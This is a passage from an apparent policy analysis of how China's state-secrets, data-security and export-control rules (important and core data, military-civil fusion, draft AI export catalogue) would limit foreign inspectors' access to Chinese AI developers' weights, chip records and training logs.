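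This open-ended category requires only one of the elements that define a state secret, the connection with national security and interests. A document can qualify even if nobody has classified it, marked it or listed it in a catalog. A training log that showed how a developer had optimised a model for military planning could fall within the category, even if the developer had never dealt with a secrecy official.

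CECC's *Governance* (2024), by a US government commission that monitors China, reports criticism that "national security" is undefined, which creates legal uncertainty for foreign companies and researchers, among others. The criticism is fair with regard to subject matter. Chinese officials also tend to describe secrecy in broad terms. Ren Kai's *“4·15”全民国家安全教育日* (2026), a secrecy-education article, argues that secrecy work should extend as far as the field of national security does. The article urges people to guard state secrets and has no legal force, but it gives little reason to expect officials to read "national security" narrowly.

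The main limit is that providing the document must be illegal, but it is unclear what makes it so. On a narrow reading, the person must have broken some other rule, such as a requirement to get approval before exporting data. A developer that handed over an unmarked log with every necessary approval would then not violate the article. On a wider reading, giving sensitive material to a foreigner without permission could be illegal in itself, even if no other rule required permission. The narrow reading is more persuasive because the word "illegally" would otherwise add very little, but the article does not settle the point.

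The absence of a mark therefore helps show that a document is not a state secret, but it is rather weak evidence that the document falls outside the other protected categories. Article 64 does not require work secrets to be marked, and the open-ended category has no marking procedure. Companies already allow for this uncertainty. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* (2024) explains that lawyers reviewing Chinese documents for foreign proceedings usually err on the side of caution, partly because the authorities might designate information as a state secret retroactively. They often keep the review inside China. The firm expected work secrets to require some changes to these reviews but not to alter their overall substance.

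Morrison Foerster advises companies to sort the data they receive from government agencies and state-owned enterprises by sensitivity and to control access accordingly. A developer preparing for an inspection could likewise keep its own chip records and training logs apart from anything a ministry had sent it. It could then ask the relevant ministry about the ministry's material without delaying its own records over work-secret concerns.

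## Important data and core data

China's data security rules can cover a training log even if it contains no state secrets and nothing from a ministry. Unlike the rules on work secrets, they clearly bind private companies.

### The two tiers

Article 21 of the Data Security Law, as translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), requires the state to grade data by their importance to economic and social development and by the danger that tampering, leaks or illegal use would cause. It describes core data as data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. It does not define important data.

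The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), in force since 1 January 2025, defines important data as data in a specific field, group or region, or of a certain precision and scale, whose leak, alteration or misuse "may directly endanger" national security, economic operation, social stability, or public health and safety. The word "directly" should exclude harm that depends on a long chain of events. For core data, the regulation refers only to other state rules, which it does not name.

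The national standard on grading data, *GB/T 43697-2024* (2024), is more detailed. It treats core data as the most sensitive part of important data and calls all other data below these two tiers general data. A grid in the standard shows how the level depends on what a leak or misuse would harm and how badly. CISTEC (2024), a Japanese centre for export-control information, has translated the grid and the rules around it.

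| What would suffer | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | Ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| Economic operation | Core | Important | General |
| Social order | Core | Important | General |
| Public interest | Core | Important | General |
| Rights of an organisation or individual | General | General | General |

The first row is the most relevant to frontier AI. Appendix E of the standard lists scientific and technological strength, key core technologies, international competitiveness and the security of AI among the matters that affect national security. If an official thought that losing a model would damage China's competitiveness, ordinary harm would be enough to grade it as important data, and serious harm would make it core data. But if a leak would only make a developer lose its lead over a domestic rival, the last row applies and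 the data are general.

State secrets are outside this system. Article 53 of the Data Security Law leaves them to the State Secrets Law, the 2025 regulation does the same for work secrets, and the standard excludes both state secrets and military data. A company therefore has to determine first whether its data are state secrets. The same harm could justify either label, since serious damage to national security is also the test for the middle level of state secret. But the consequences differ a good deal, because a company can keep using important data and share them with Chinese partners under contract, provided it assesses the risks.

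A company that holds important data must put a member of its management team in charge of data security and send the authorities a risk assessment every year. The assessment describes the type, quantity and storage location of the data but not their contents.

### Catalogs, declarations and notices

Each sector regulator and region draws up its own catalog of important data, and a national coordination body oversees the catalogs. The Data Security Law lists industry, telecommunications, transport, finance, natural resources, health, education and technology as examples of regulated sectors. AI is not on that list, so an AI developer could plausibly come under several regulators.

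Companies must identify important data themselves and declare them. If the responsible region or department confirms that the data are important, it must promptly notify the company or announce the fact publicly.

Under a March 2024 rule, which Geopolitechs' *China presented a gift to foreign executives by loosening data export rules* (2024) translates in full, a company needs a security assessment to export important data only if an authority has notified it that the data are important or has publicly designated them as such. The 2025 regulation repeats the rule and applies it even to data that the company itself has declared important.

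According to Geopolitechs, officials had struggled for years over whether catalogs and identification criteria could be public. The wording lets them either publish a category or tell a company privately. The final version also added the duty to identify and declare important data, which Geopolitechs attributes to security-minded officials who worried that companies would otherwise not disclose data the authorities had missed.

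This gives companies better protection than they have under the State Secrets Law, where an appraiser may find after a disclosure that an unmarked file was secret. A company that exports data without a notice can point to an express rule that it needed no assessment. The rule removes only the assessment, and a company that fails to identify and declare important data still risks a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million if the consequences are serious. *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data* (Huld, 2024) therefore goes slightly too far in saying that data no regulator has identified as important will not count as important.

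The protection also lasts only until the authorities give notice, and nothing in the rule prevents a regulator from notifying a developer shortly before an inspection. Because a notice can be private, foreign inspectors might not know about it until the developer refused to hand over a file.

### Factors that could reach AI

Appendix G of the standard lists eighteen factors for identifying important data. The standard is a recommended one, written for regulators to use "for reference". Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, calls it the technical backbone of the important-data system and says that sector regulators must follow it when they build catalogs. That overstates its formal status but probably describes its influence fairly, because no other general test covers every sector. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Douyin (ByteDance's Chinese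 video business) helped draft the standard, so companies that develop AI probably know the factors well.

Matching a factor is not supposed to be enough by itself. The appendix says that data must also meet the standard's general conditions for important data, which include the harm levels in the grid. Six factors could reach frontier AI:

| Factor | What the standard covers | AI records it might reach |
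|---|---|---|
| Technology | Data bearing on China's technological strength, its international competitiveness or export-controlled items | Weights, training code, experimental results |
| Critical infrastructure | Configurations, network layouts, audit logs and core hardware assets that could help a cyberattack | Chip lists and system logs from a designated data centre |
| Military use | Data that others could use in an attack on China, or that reflect its reserves, mobilisation or combat capability | Records of computing capacity reserved for the armed forces |
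| Foreign restrictions | Data on trade in special items, or on the use of special equipment, that could help others impose discriminatory measures on China | Inventories of foreign chips under export restrictions |
| Economic competitiveness | Unpublished statistics and the trade secrets of key companies | National chip totals, a leading developer's logs |
| AI security | Data that may affect the security of AI | Unclear, because the standard gives no examples |

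The last column is inference, since the appendix names none of these records.

The technology factor fits model weights best, but its wording is ambiguous. Its examples include source code, chip layouts, technical plans, "important parameters", experimental data and test reports. Linklaters' *China* (2024), a law firm's note, connects the source code and parameters to export-controlled items. On that reading, weights would match these examples only if export controls covered the model. CISTEC's translation also allows a wider reading, in which the parameters of any technology important to China's competitiveness could qualify. The wider reading fits the factor's opening words better, because they list competitiveness and export control as alternatives.

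The critical-infrastructure factor depends on a prior official decision, because the authorities designate the operators of critical information infrastructure. The term means networks and systems whose failure or loss of data could seriously harm national security or the public. A list of chips in an ordinary commercial data centre would not match this factor just because the chips were powerful. But if the data centre ran a designated system, the same list could reveal that system's core hardware.

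Linklaters found that the final standard included a factor for AI security that was not in a draft leaked a year earlier. The final standard also dropped some entries, including data affecting the political system and unpublished government data. The firm's initial guess was that these had moved up to core data or state secrets. If so, a record's absence from Appendix G could occasionally mean that officials consider it more sensitive than important data.

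### Industry guides and Beijing's list

The industry ministry has its own guides for identifying important data, YD/T 4981-2024 for industry and YD/T 3867-2024 for telecommunications. According to Cory, the industrial rules took effect in April 2025. The city of Beijing's measures on data exports, *数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）* (2026), refer officials to both guides and add examples. The electronics examples include advanced chip design, and the design data, algorithms and architecture of major computing equipment. The telecommunications examples include construction plans, performance figures and maintenance data for important network facilities. A large computing centre could fall under either heading, but neither sets a threshold in chips or FLOP.

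The city of Beijing's examples for AI services are training data, algorithm source code, key component data and control programs that may affect national security or the public interest. Officials use these examples only where the sector regulator has no clear criteria. Research institutes also have a standard for grading scientific data, *GBT43705 2025* (2025), which cites the national standard. It could be relevant to an institute's experimental records if they count as scientific data.

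The March 2024 rule lets free-trade zones draw up "negative lists" of data that need an assessment or another export procedure. Data not on the list can leave the country without these procedures. Beijing's first list, in August 2024, covered five sectors, including AI training data, and specified 198 data fields, according to Han Kun. The city issued a new edition on 11 May 2026 and extended its coverage from the free-trade zone to the whole municipality (Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026)). The change affects several leading developers based in the city, such as Zhipu and Moonshot AI.

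The new edition is the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*. Its AI section sets these thresholds for personal information in data exported for model training, algorithm development or product testing, counted from 1 January each year:

- Audio needs an assessment if it contains sensitive personal information about 50,000 people or more.
- The same threshold applies to images.
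- Text needs an assessment at 100,000 people.

For other uses, the thresholds are 1 million people for ordinary personal information and 10,000 for sensitive information.

The AI section sets no minimum quantity for important data. It requires an assessment of "high-value sensitive data" that a company collects or produces in research and development and that relate to the industry's competitiveness. The examples are algorithm source code, key component data, control programs, test data and 基础模型数据 ("foundation model data"). The last term could mean a foundation model's weights, the data used to build the model, or both.

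A note to the section supports the narrower meaning. It defines AI training data as the personal information and important data in the input samples used to train a machine-learning model. Weights are a product of training, so they would not qualify. But the section also lists source code, which is not an input sample either, so the drafters evidently did not apply their own definition strictly.

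The section on self-driving cars is more explicit, naming algorithm parameters, source code and training data where they affect China's technological strength or international competitiveness. So officials clearly thought that a model's parameters could be important data. Because they named parameters here, leaving them out of the AI section looks somewhat deliberate. The list is therefore decent evidence that Beijing could treat weights as important data, but much weaker evidence that it already does.

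Computing facilities do not appear in the AI section, but the section on trade and logistics could affect checks on chips because it covers customs records of key companies in fields including chip manufacturing and AI. The threshold is a quarter of a company's import and export records for the year, or more than 1,000 customs declarations. A customs broker serving a large AI company could easily meet it, and the broker's files would be useful for checking the company's chip inventory.

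Companies in the listed sectors can find out in advance whether their data are on the list. They apply to their district, which has 10 working days to review the application, and the city's reviewing agencies then have another 10. If the data are not on the list, officials must tell the company that they can flow freely. The result is valid for three years. However, the AI section applies only to exports of training data, so the procedure does not cover everything an inspector might want. For a log of chips and hours, a developer would probably have to rely on the national rules.

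Other cities have their own lists. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区、国家服务业扩大开放综合试点地区（上海）数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* also applies across the city, but it excludes operators of critical information infrastructure and leaves unlisted sectors to the national rules. Developers with similar records could therefore need different approvals depending on where they are registered.

### Derived and combined data

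Huld explains that the standard defines derived data as the product of processing such as statistics, correlation, data mining, aggregation or the removal of identifying details. Derived data do not automatically take the grade of their source. The grader has to consider their "depth", meaning how much hidden or detailed information the processing has brought out. An average across a thousand data centres may reveal less than the original entries, while matching electricity use with chip numbers may reveal much more.

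As under the secrecy rules, graders also have to consider what data would reveal when combined. If factors give different levels, the highest applies. The 2025 regulation's reference to precision and scale has the same effect.

If 40 operators each report how many chips they have and in which city, a regulator might reasonably grade each report as general data. The combined reports could show how much computing capacity China has and where most of it is, which might meet the test for important data. If they also showed each building's address and which chips the armed forces used, a regulator could argue that they were core data.

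The national rules set no general threshold for when this happens, but Beijing's list sets a few for particular fields. Besides its thresholds for a single company, the list covers customs data that could reveal the state of strategically important industries, once someone has processed the records of more than 10,000 companies or 100,000 declarations in a year. Officials therefore seem to worry about data that reveals the state of a whole industry. These numbers are a poor guide to when chip data would count, however, because a few dozen operators could hold most of a country's AI computing capacity.

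An inspectorate that collected small disclosures from many companies could create important data by combining them. The rules are unclear about who would have to identify the combined set as important data. Each company can assess only its own records, so a regulator would probably have to grade the combined set before the inspectorate received it. Collecting running totals instead of site-by-site entries would reduce the problem, though a national total could still be sensitive.

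### Are model weights data?

Article 3 of the Data Security Law defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form". A weights file is an electronic record of numbers, so it seems to fit. Weights make a program work rather than describe something, such as a patient or a road, but so does source code, and both the national standard and Beijing's list treat source code as data. The 2025 regulation has a narrower term, "network data", for electronic data handled or generated through networks. Weights trained on a cluster of linked servers should meet that definition too.

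Weights might also count as derived data, since training is a kind of statistical processing of a very large dataset. This would matter most if the training data were sensitive. A model trained on hospital records might reproduce some of them, for example, so a regulator could reasonably want to control both the records and the model. The argument is less useful for a general model trained mostly on public text, because the sensitivity of the text is a poor measure of what a foreign government could do with the weights. A regulator would have to grade those weights by their own effects.

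The main alternative view is that weights are technology and should be governed by export-control law. The Beijing Municipal Government has moved somewhat in this direction. Its earlier list, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024), counted data on export-controlled technology as important data and cited entries in the national export catalogue. The current edition leaves exports of such technology to the export laws. Developers would prefer this arrangement because they could deal with one authority instead of two.

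Model weights can be both technology and data. Article 25 of the Data Security Law provides for export controls on data that are controlled items, which would make little sense if controlled items could not also be data. Beijing's grading rules still give data on catalogued technology as an example of important data, although the list now puts the export of such data under other rules. The October 2026 export draft also uses the terms "core data" and "important data".

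Weights are probably data, and they may also be export-controlled technology. Almost every file a company has is data, however, so this alone does not make weights important data. That depends on how much harm their loss would do and on whether an authority has notified the developer or published a category that covers them. For a Beijing developer, the reference to "foundation model data" might already count as publishing such a category.

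### The security assessment

Under the 2025 regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, runs the security assessment for important data that a company collects or produces in China. It has three steps:

1. The company assesses whether the export is lawful and necessary and what risks it creates.
2. It applies to the CAC through the provincial cyberspace office.
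3. The CAC makes its own assessment and decides whether the data can leave.

A favourable result lasts three years, and the company can apply for another three. During that time it must keep to the purpose, method, scope, type and scale of data that the CAC assessed. Under an agreement, one approval might cover several years of monthly reports of the same kind. An inspector who found something suspicious and wanted an extra category of log would probably need a new approval, which could take too long to be of much use.

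A company must also do a risk assessment before it provides important data to anyone else. The assessment must consider the recipient's integrity and compliance, and whether the contract would effectively bind the recipient to protect the data. A treaty inspectorate's staff would likely have immunity, which would complicate the assessment. The regulation waives the assessment for statutory duties and obligations, and this exception might apply if China wrote the inspections into its own law. The exception does not extend to the CAC's approval.

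Negotiators should not assume that a treaty would remove the need for that approval. Article 36 of the regulation says that treaty provisions on sending personal information abroad may prevail over the regulation's own conditions, but it has no equivalent for important data. China could still agree to such a provision, or the CAC could approve whatever the treaty required.

The decision is also unlikely to be purely technical. Cory, a strong critic of Chinese data policy, points out that the CAC is formally both a Communist Party body and a state regulator, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell regulatory decisions from political ones. But this also suggests that approval could come quickly if the leadership wanted the agreement to work.

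A company that exports important data without the required assessment can be fined 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or 1 million to 10 million in serious cases, and may lose its licence. DigiChina's English translation of Article 46 omits the higher range, which appears in the Chinese text. Giving data to foreign enforcement bodies without approval carries separate penalties.

Breaches of the core data rules that endanger national sovereignty, security or development interests carry fines of 2 million to 10 million yuan and possible prosecution. Neither the March 2024 rule nor the 2025 regulation has a specific procedure for sending core data abroad, and Beijing keeps core data off its list. If an authority graded a developer's weights as core data, the developer would have no published route for exporting them.

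## When military work makes civilian AI secret

A developer whose weights and logs are ordinary commercial data can still hold state secrets if it works for the armed forces. Chinese policy encourages companies to do such work.

### The policy and its vocabulary

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and infrastructure between the civilian economy and the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. The official goal is an "integrated national strategic system", in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can draw on civilian technology and private firms can compete for defence contracts.

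Beijing has used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years. The reasons are unclear, but McFaul and colleagues consider the goals unchanged. The shift in wording makes little difference to secrecy because the State Secrets Law does not mention fusion. A company normally acquires military secrets through a classified task, usually under a contract.

### From the military catalogs to a contract

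The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, writes the military secrecy catalogs and, under Article 63 of the law as published by Xinhua, makes the forces' own secrecy rules. Only the body that classified a secret, or its superior, can declassify it early or change who may know it. For a military project, that would normally be a military body, so a civilian ministry could not by itself open the project to inspectors. An AI agreement would probably need the Commission's support as well as the diplomats'.

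Weapons makers need a secrecy qualification, which a 2022 standard from a Beijing military-civil fusion association calls an important precondition for entering the military market. The standard is for consultants who prepare firms for the official review. They check foreign investors' direct and indirect shares in the company, and whether its directors, senior managers and project staff have foreign nationality, residence rights abroad or spouses from outside mainland China. Whoever controls the company must promise to stay in control while the qualification lasts.

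The company then has to decide which of its departments, posts and rooms are classified, and keep a register of classified computers and storage devices. These records would help in an inspection, because a qualified company should already know which parts of its work are classified.

A company that does classified weapons work without the qualification must stop and may lose its earnings from the work. A qualified company that breaks the rules can lose its qualification in the worst cases. Military research also has its own regulations, which the government revised in 2025. They cover confidentiality as well as quality and cost, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025).

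A military customer does not automatically make a project secret. Under Nanchang Hangkong University's 2015 rules on defence research, a project keeps the classification level it arrives with. A project that arrives without one is in principle unclassified, though the university can propose a level if the work involves state secrets. The rules also create an "internal control" grade for projects that might involve secrets but have no level. Staff manage these much like classified projects and must keep the core content off computers connected to the internet. An inspector could therefore find a project closed even though nobody had classified it.

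These are one university's rules, but recent practice at Tsinghua, a leading university for AI research, also ties secrecy to the project. Tsinghua keeps its transferred defence research files in a separate classified store, where readers need approval and may not take photographs (Tsinghua University, 2025). Its companion rules on project archives cover data and other records that a defence project produces. Presumably, only the training logs of the university's military models would go into such an archive.

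### One model, one customer, one cluster

Suppose a private laboratory has published a base model, a general model that others can adapt. A PLA unit gives the laboratory a classified contract for a version that helps plan air defence, and supplies records of past exercises. The laboratory fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. It uses 500 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, and the rest do commercial work.

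| Item | Does secrecy attach? | Could it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Public base model | No | Later military use does not make it secret |
| Fine-tuned version | Probably | To later models built from it |
| Fine-tuning data | Yes for the exercise records; usually no for public material | To copies, summaries and perhaps the finished model |
| Data centre | Yes for the classified system and its records | To shared logs, site totals and perhaps the building |

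The base model is the easiest case. Officials cannot classify weights that are already public, and the laboratory did not make the base model under the contract. The second reason should also protect an unpublished base model that the laboratory trained earlier for its own purposes, unless the contract covers that model. The military's choice of model might still be secret, so the laboratory could be free to show an inspector the weights but not to say who uses them.

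The exercise records arrive already classified, and the laboratory must protect them at that level. Any public manuals and news reports its staff add stay public. The selection of documents could be more sensitive than the documents themselves, because a list of the foreign radars the model had to learn about would reveal something about Chinese planning.

The fine-tuned weights are harder. The drafters of the rules on derivative classification clearly had documents in mind. Fine-tuning does not summarise the exercise records in the ordinary sense, but the weights may retain parts of them that a user could recover by asking the right questions. The Beijing association's standard defines a "secret product" as one that contains state secrets or reveals them through observation, testing or analysis. A model that could repeat details of an exercise fits this definition fairly well. If so, letting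 an inspector put questions to the model could disclose a secret even if the inspector never received the file. (An October 2026 draft would also ban the export of AI agents for defence, whatever their secrecy status.)

If the contract had no classification level and the customer supplied only public text, as it might for a translation tool, the fine-tuned weights would probably not be secret. Even in the classified case, the laboratory may be able to store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, and leave the base weights untouched. The adapter would then be the secret part of the model.

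If the laboratory used the military version to train its next commercial model, that model could also be treated as secret. An official might argue that the new weights also contained the exercise records, and the laboratory would find this difficult to disprove. A careful laboratory would therefore keep its military and commercial models separate. Under Article 36 of the 2025 provisions, the lead organisation in a joint project decides on classification after consulting its partners. If a military institute led the project, its view would normally prevail over the laboratory's.

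### What happens to a shared cluster

Running a military job does not make ordinary commercial chips a state secret. But Article 31 of the State Secrets Law forbids anyone to store or process state secrets on an unclassified system. It also forbids connecting a classified system to the internet, or exchanging information between the two, without the required protection. Classified systems must pass an inspection before use.

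The laboratory therefore cannot lawfully run the air-defence job on its commercial cluster and has to put the 500 chips in a separate classified system. Any military work on a cluster that also runs civilian jobs should be unclassified, so the cluster's logs would have no special status under the secrecy rules. If the laboratory has broken the rules, the secrecy administration can order it to stop using the equipment, which gives the laboratory a reason to keep inspectors away.

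The law also restricts moving chips back to commercial work. A company may not sell retired classified equipment or use it for something else before technical treatment, which presumably means at least wiping it. This makes it harder to shift chips between the two parts of the site, so an inspector's count of each part should stay accurate for longer.

Even when military and civilian work are properly separated, an inspector can work out how many chips the military system has by subtraction. If the inspector knows that the site has 10,000 chips and sees complete records for 9,500, the military system must have 500. If the military customer considers that number secret, the laboratory would have to withhold either the site total or some of the civilian records. The rules on data that become secret when linked give officials a basis for demanding this. The inspector could not then confirm that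 the declared jobs account for all the chips, even though nearly all the jobs are civilian.

The Place where military work is done can also be a state secret. Under Article 40 of the law, nobody may open military restricted zones, or other closed places that are themselves state secrets, to outsiders without official approval. Separate regulations on important military-industrial facilities took effect on 15 September 2025, as Global Times' *China unveils regulations on protecting military industrial facilities* (2025) reported. They cover buildings and sites used to research, produce, test or store important weapons and equipment, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on protection of military-industrial facilities* (2025).

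A 2017 consultation draft on military-industrial facilities included data centres but would have protected only sites on an official list. The draft has no legal force, but it shows that data centres were already being considered as possible military-industrial facilities. A hall of commercial servers with one locked military room seems unlikely to be listed, but a data centre used mainly for weapons design would be a much stronger candidate, and an inspector might be refused entry.

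### What procurement records show

McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked a sample by hand. They defined AI broadly, including drones, virtual reality and logistics systems as well as language models.

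The notices name 1,560 winners. The study looks closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts, after counting subsidiaries with their parents. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. Such companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned enterprises or research institutions did. But their contracts were small:

| Type of supplier | Average contract, where the notice gave a value |
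|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $161,438 |

Eleven of the fifteen suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions linked to the defence sector. The most successful private company, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. iFlytek, a well-known AI company, used to own iFlytek Digital, and iFlytek executives were among its later owners.

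The study is good evidence that the PLA buys AI from a wide range of companies. It is much weaker evidence of how many of them hold secrets, because the dataset leaves out classified documents. Some of the public contract titles are deliberately vague, such as "a certain model algorithm" for a contract worth almost $700,000. The study also notes that a successful public bid can lead to contracts that are never advertised, so the public record almost certainly understates the amount of military work.

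There is less evidence about particular commercial models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. It gives no exact count, and the procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of them, 100 Trust, is eligible for classified work and sells AI hardware based mainly on Huawei chips.

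These contractors adapted DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, and the article does not show that DeepSeek did the work. A developer may not know that the military is using its public weights. In 2024 there were reports that the PLA had adapted Llama, a model published by the American company Meta. Meta objected that this broke its terms of use, but The Diplomat pointed out that Meta could never enforce those terms against the PLA. An inspector looking for the secret version of a DeepSeek model would probably have to visit the contractor or the military customer.

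Military research institutes have been enthusiastic about DeepSeek, with reservations. The Jamestown Foundation cites papers from the National University of Defense Technology that recommend it for drones and electronic warfare, and a fighter-aircraft designer who said his team was using it. Other military researchers complained that one DeepSeek model was too large for small drones and that a smaller one sometimes chose targets too aggressively. CSET researchers later examined thousands of procurement requests over three years, as reported in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The requests ranged from unmanned combat vehicles to ship tracking, but the PLA may have received far less than it asked for.

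The US government has made more direct allegations. In January 2025 the Defense Department added the Chinese internet company Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, which Tencent called a mistake. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the Chinese military target the United States, which Alibaba denied. These allegations are weak evidence that the companies' work is secret. The Defense Department's list also covers companies that contribute to military-civil fusion, so a company can appear on it without a classified Chinese contract.

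### How much of a laboratory would be closed?

Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that any Chinese company can serve as an instrument of state power. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist the intelligence services, and he says no company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the party. On this view, every leading laboratory is a potential military contractor. The government could also give a laboratory a classified contract shortly before an inspection, which would put some of its weights and logs off limits to inspectors.

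Other evidence suggests that fusion is patchier in practice. About 1,200 of the 1,560 winners in the CSET dataset won only one contract, and Remler concedes that practical obstacles slow military adoption. Some of these obstacles date back to at least 2014, when *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, a Chinese policy document translated by CSET, listed four separate approvals for military suppliers, covering secrecy, quality systems, production licences and contractor status. It described cumbersome reviews, long waits and high barriers to entry, and set out plans to reduce them. The checks on foreign investment may still deter large internet companies with many foreign shareholders, although they could perhaps put their military work in separate subsidiaries.

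The two views can be reconciled, because Remler's argument is mainly about what the party could demand, while the procurement records show what the PLA has openly bought. Even a laboratory that could not refuse a classified contract has no secrets from such work until it receives one. The view that secrecy is patchy is therefore the better guide to how much is secret today. If that view is right, an inspector could in principle see most of a typical laboratory's weights and records, subject to the other rules on data and exports, but one or two projects would be closed to inspection.

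Remler's view is more useful for judging how long that access would last. An agreement that exempted all military work would let the Chinese government decide how much of each laboratory to close. The amount of computing power in the closed part would then matter more than the number of secret files. At the speed assumed in the first section's example, 500 chips running for a year could perform about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the computation in the training run described there. With 5,000 chips, the closed part could complete two such runs in a year, and inspectors who saw only the civilian part would have no record of either.

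## How model weights would be treated

Chinese laboratories typically develop most of their models without a classified contract. The most direct official evidence of how the state would treat the weights of these models comes from export law. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries jointly issued Announcement 48 (商务部, 2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those whose export is prohibited or requires a licence. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI, and the proposed controls cover the weights of the largest models.

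### A draft catalogue and a duty already in force

The additions to the catalogue are only a draft, on which the public could comment until 15 November. But the announcement also created a registration duty, which took effect on the day of publication and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register on the commerce ministry's online platform, even if the export had already begun. Four situations trigger the duty:

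- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling intellectual property
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
- a change that makes a foreign party the owner or actual controller of technology in China
- any other situation that the ministry specifies later

Registration is different from permission, and the announcement sets out no procedure for refusing a registration. In the ministry's published answers to questions, a spokesperson described registration as a way to learn about demand for exports and guard against possible risks. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists several open points, including what counts as a change of actual control.

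The July 2025 catalogue, available in English as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), applies until the revision takes effect. In principle, a developer could therefore send a large model's weights abroad today after registering, if no existing catalogue entry or data rule prevented it. Doing so without asking the ministry first would be rash, since the ministry can add triggers at any time.

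The ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's note dated 20 November, says the list of technologies and the range of activities that need registering were both unsettled. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 1 and 3 December, still call the changes proposed. But both read as though they were written during the comment period, so they are weak evidence of where things stood in December.

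On 30 November the ministry explained new export controls on robots, which take effect on 29 December and extend to software for training the AI models of walking robots, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026), which relays a report by Ars Technica. These controls belong to the separate regime for dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), so they do not settle what will happen to the draft catalogue.

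### What the draft would restrict or ban

The draft would ban the export of 6 AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订*, an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The following entries concern models and agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools).

| Technology | Test in the draft | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
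| Models trained on core data | Trained on China's core data, then provided as a service | Ban |
| Models trained on important data | Trained on China's important data, then provided as a service, with two exclusions | Licence |
| Core technology of large models | At least 10^26 FLOP, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-10 rank | Licence |
| Agents for highly sensitive settings | High performance, for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
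| Other agents | Task planning, multi-agent work, tool use or game-theoretic decisions above set thresholds | Licence |
| AI-driven malicious code | Generates and alters code that can attack the same sensitive systems, above set thresholds | Ban |
| AI-assisted search for software vulnerabilities | Meets specified benchmarks | Licence |

The remaining AI entries cover the detection of synthetic media, speech and translation technology, chip design and large computing clusters.

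"Core technology" in the third row includes weights, key checkpoints, underlying source code, architecture design, and techniques for optimising training and speeding up the finished model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies that sending any one of these abroad on its own could count as exporting core technology. If inspectors outside China wanted to rerun part of a training run from a checkpoint, the developer would need a licence to send them the checkpoint, even if the final weights stayed in China.

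The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines the second and third rows, implying that a model needs a licence only if it was trained on important data and is also very large or highly ranked. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give more detailed and more persuasive accounts. They list the rows separately, so on their reading a large model needs a licence whatever data it was trained on.

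No Chinese training run yet meets the first of the three alternative tests, which sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The 10,000-chip cluster in the first section's example would need about 290 days to reach it.

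The parameter test catches more because of how Chinese laboratories build their models. Many use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on any given piece of text. A common estimate of training computation counts only that active part:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The name of one Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba had trained it on a hypothetical 35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the run would have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A model of the same size with every parameter active would have needed about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The Alibaba model would therefore fall well below the computation threshold but exceed the parameter threshold.

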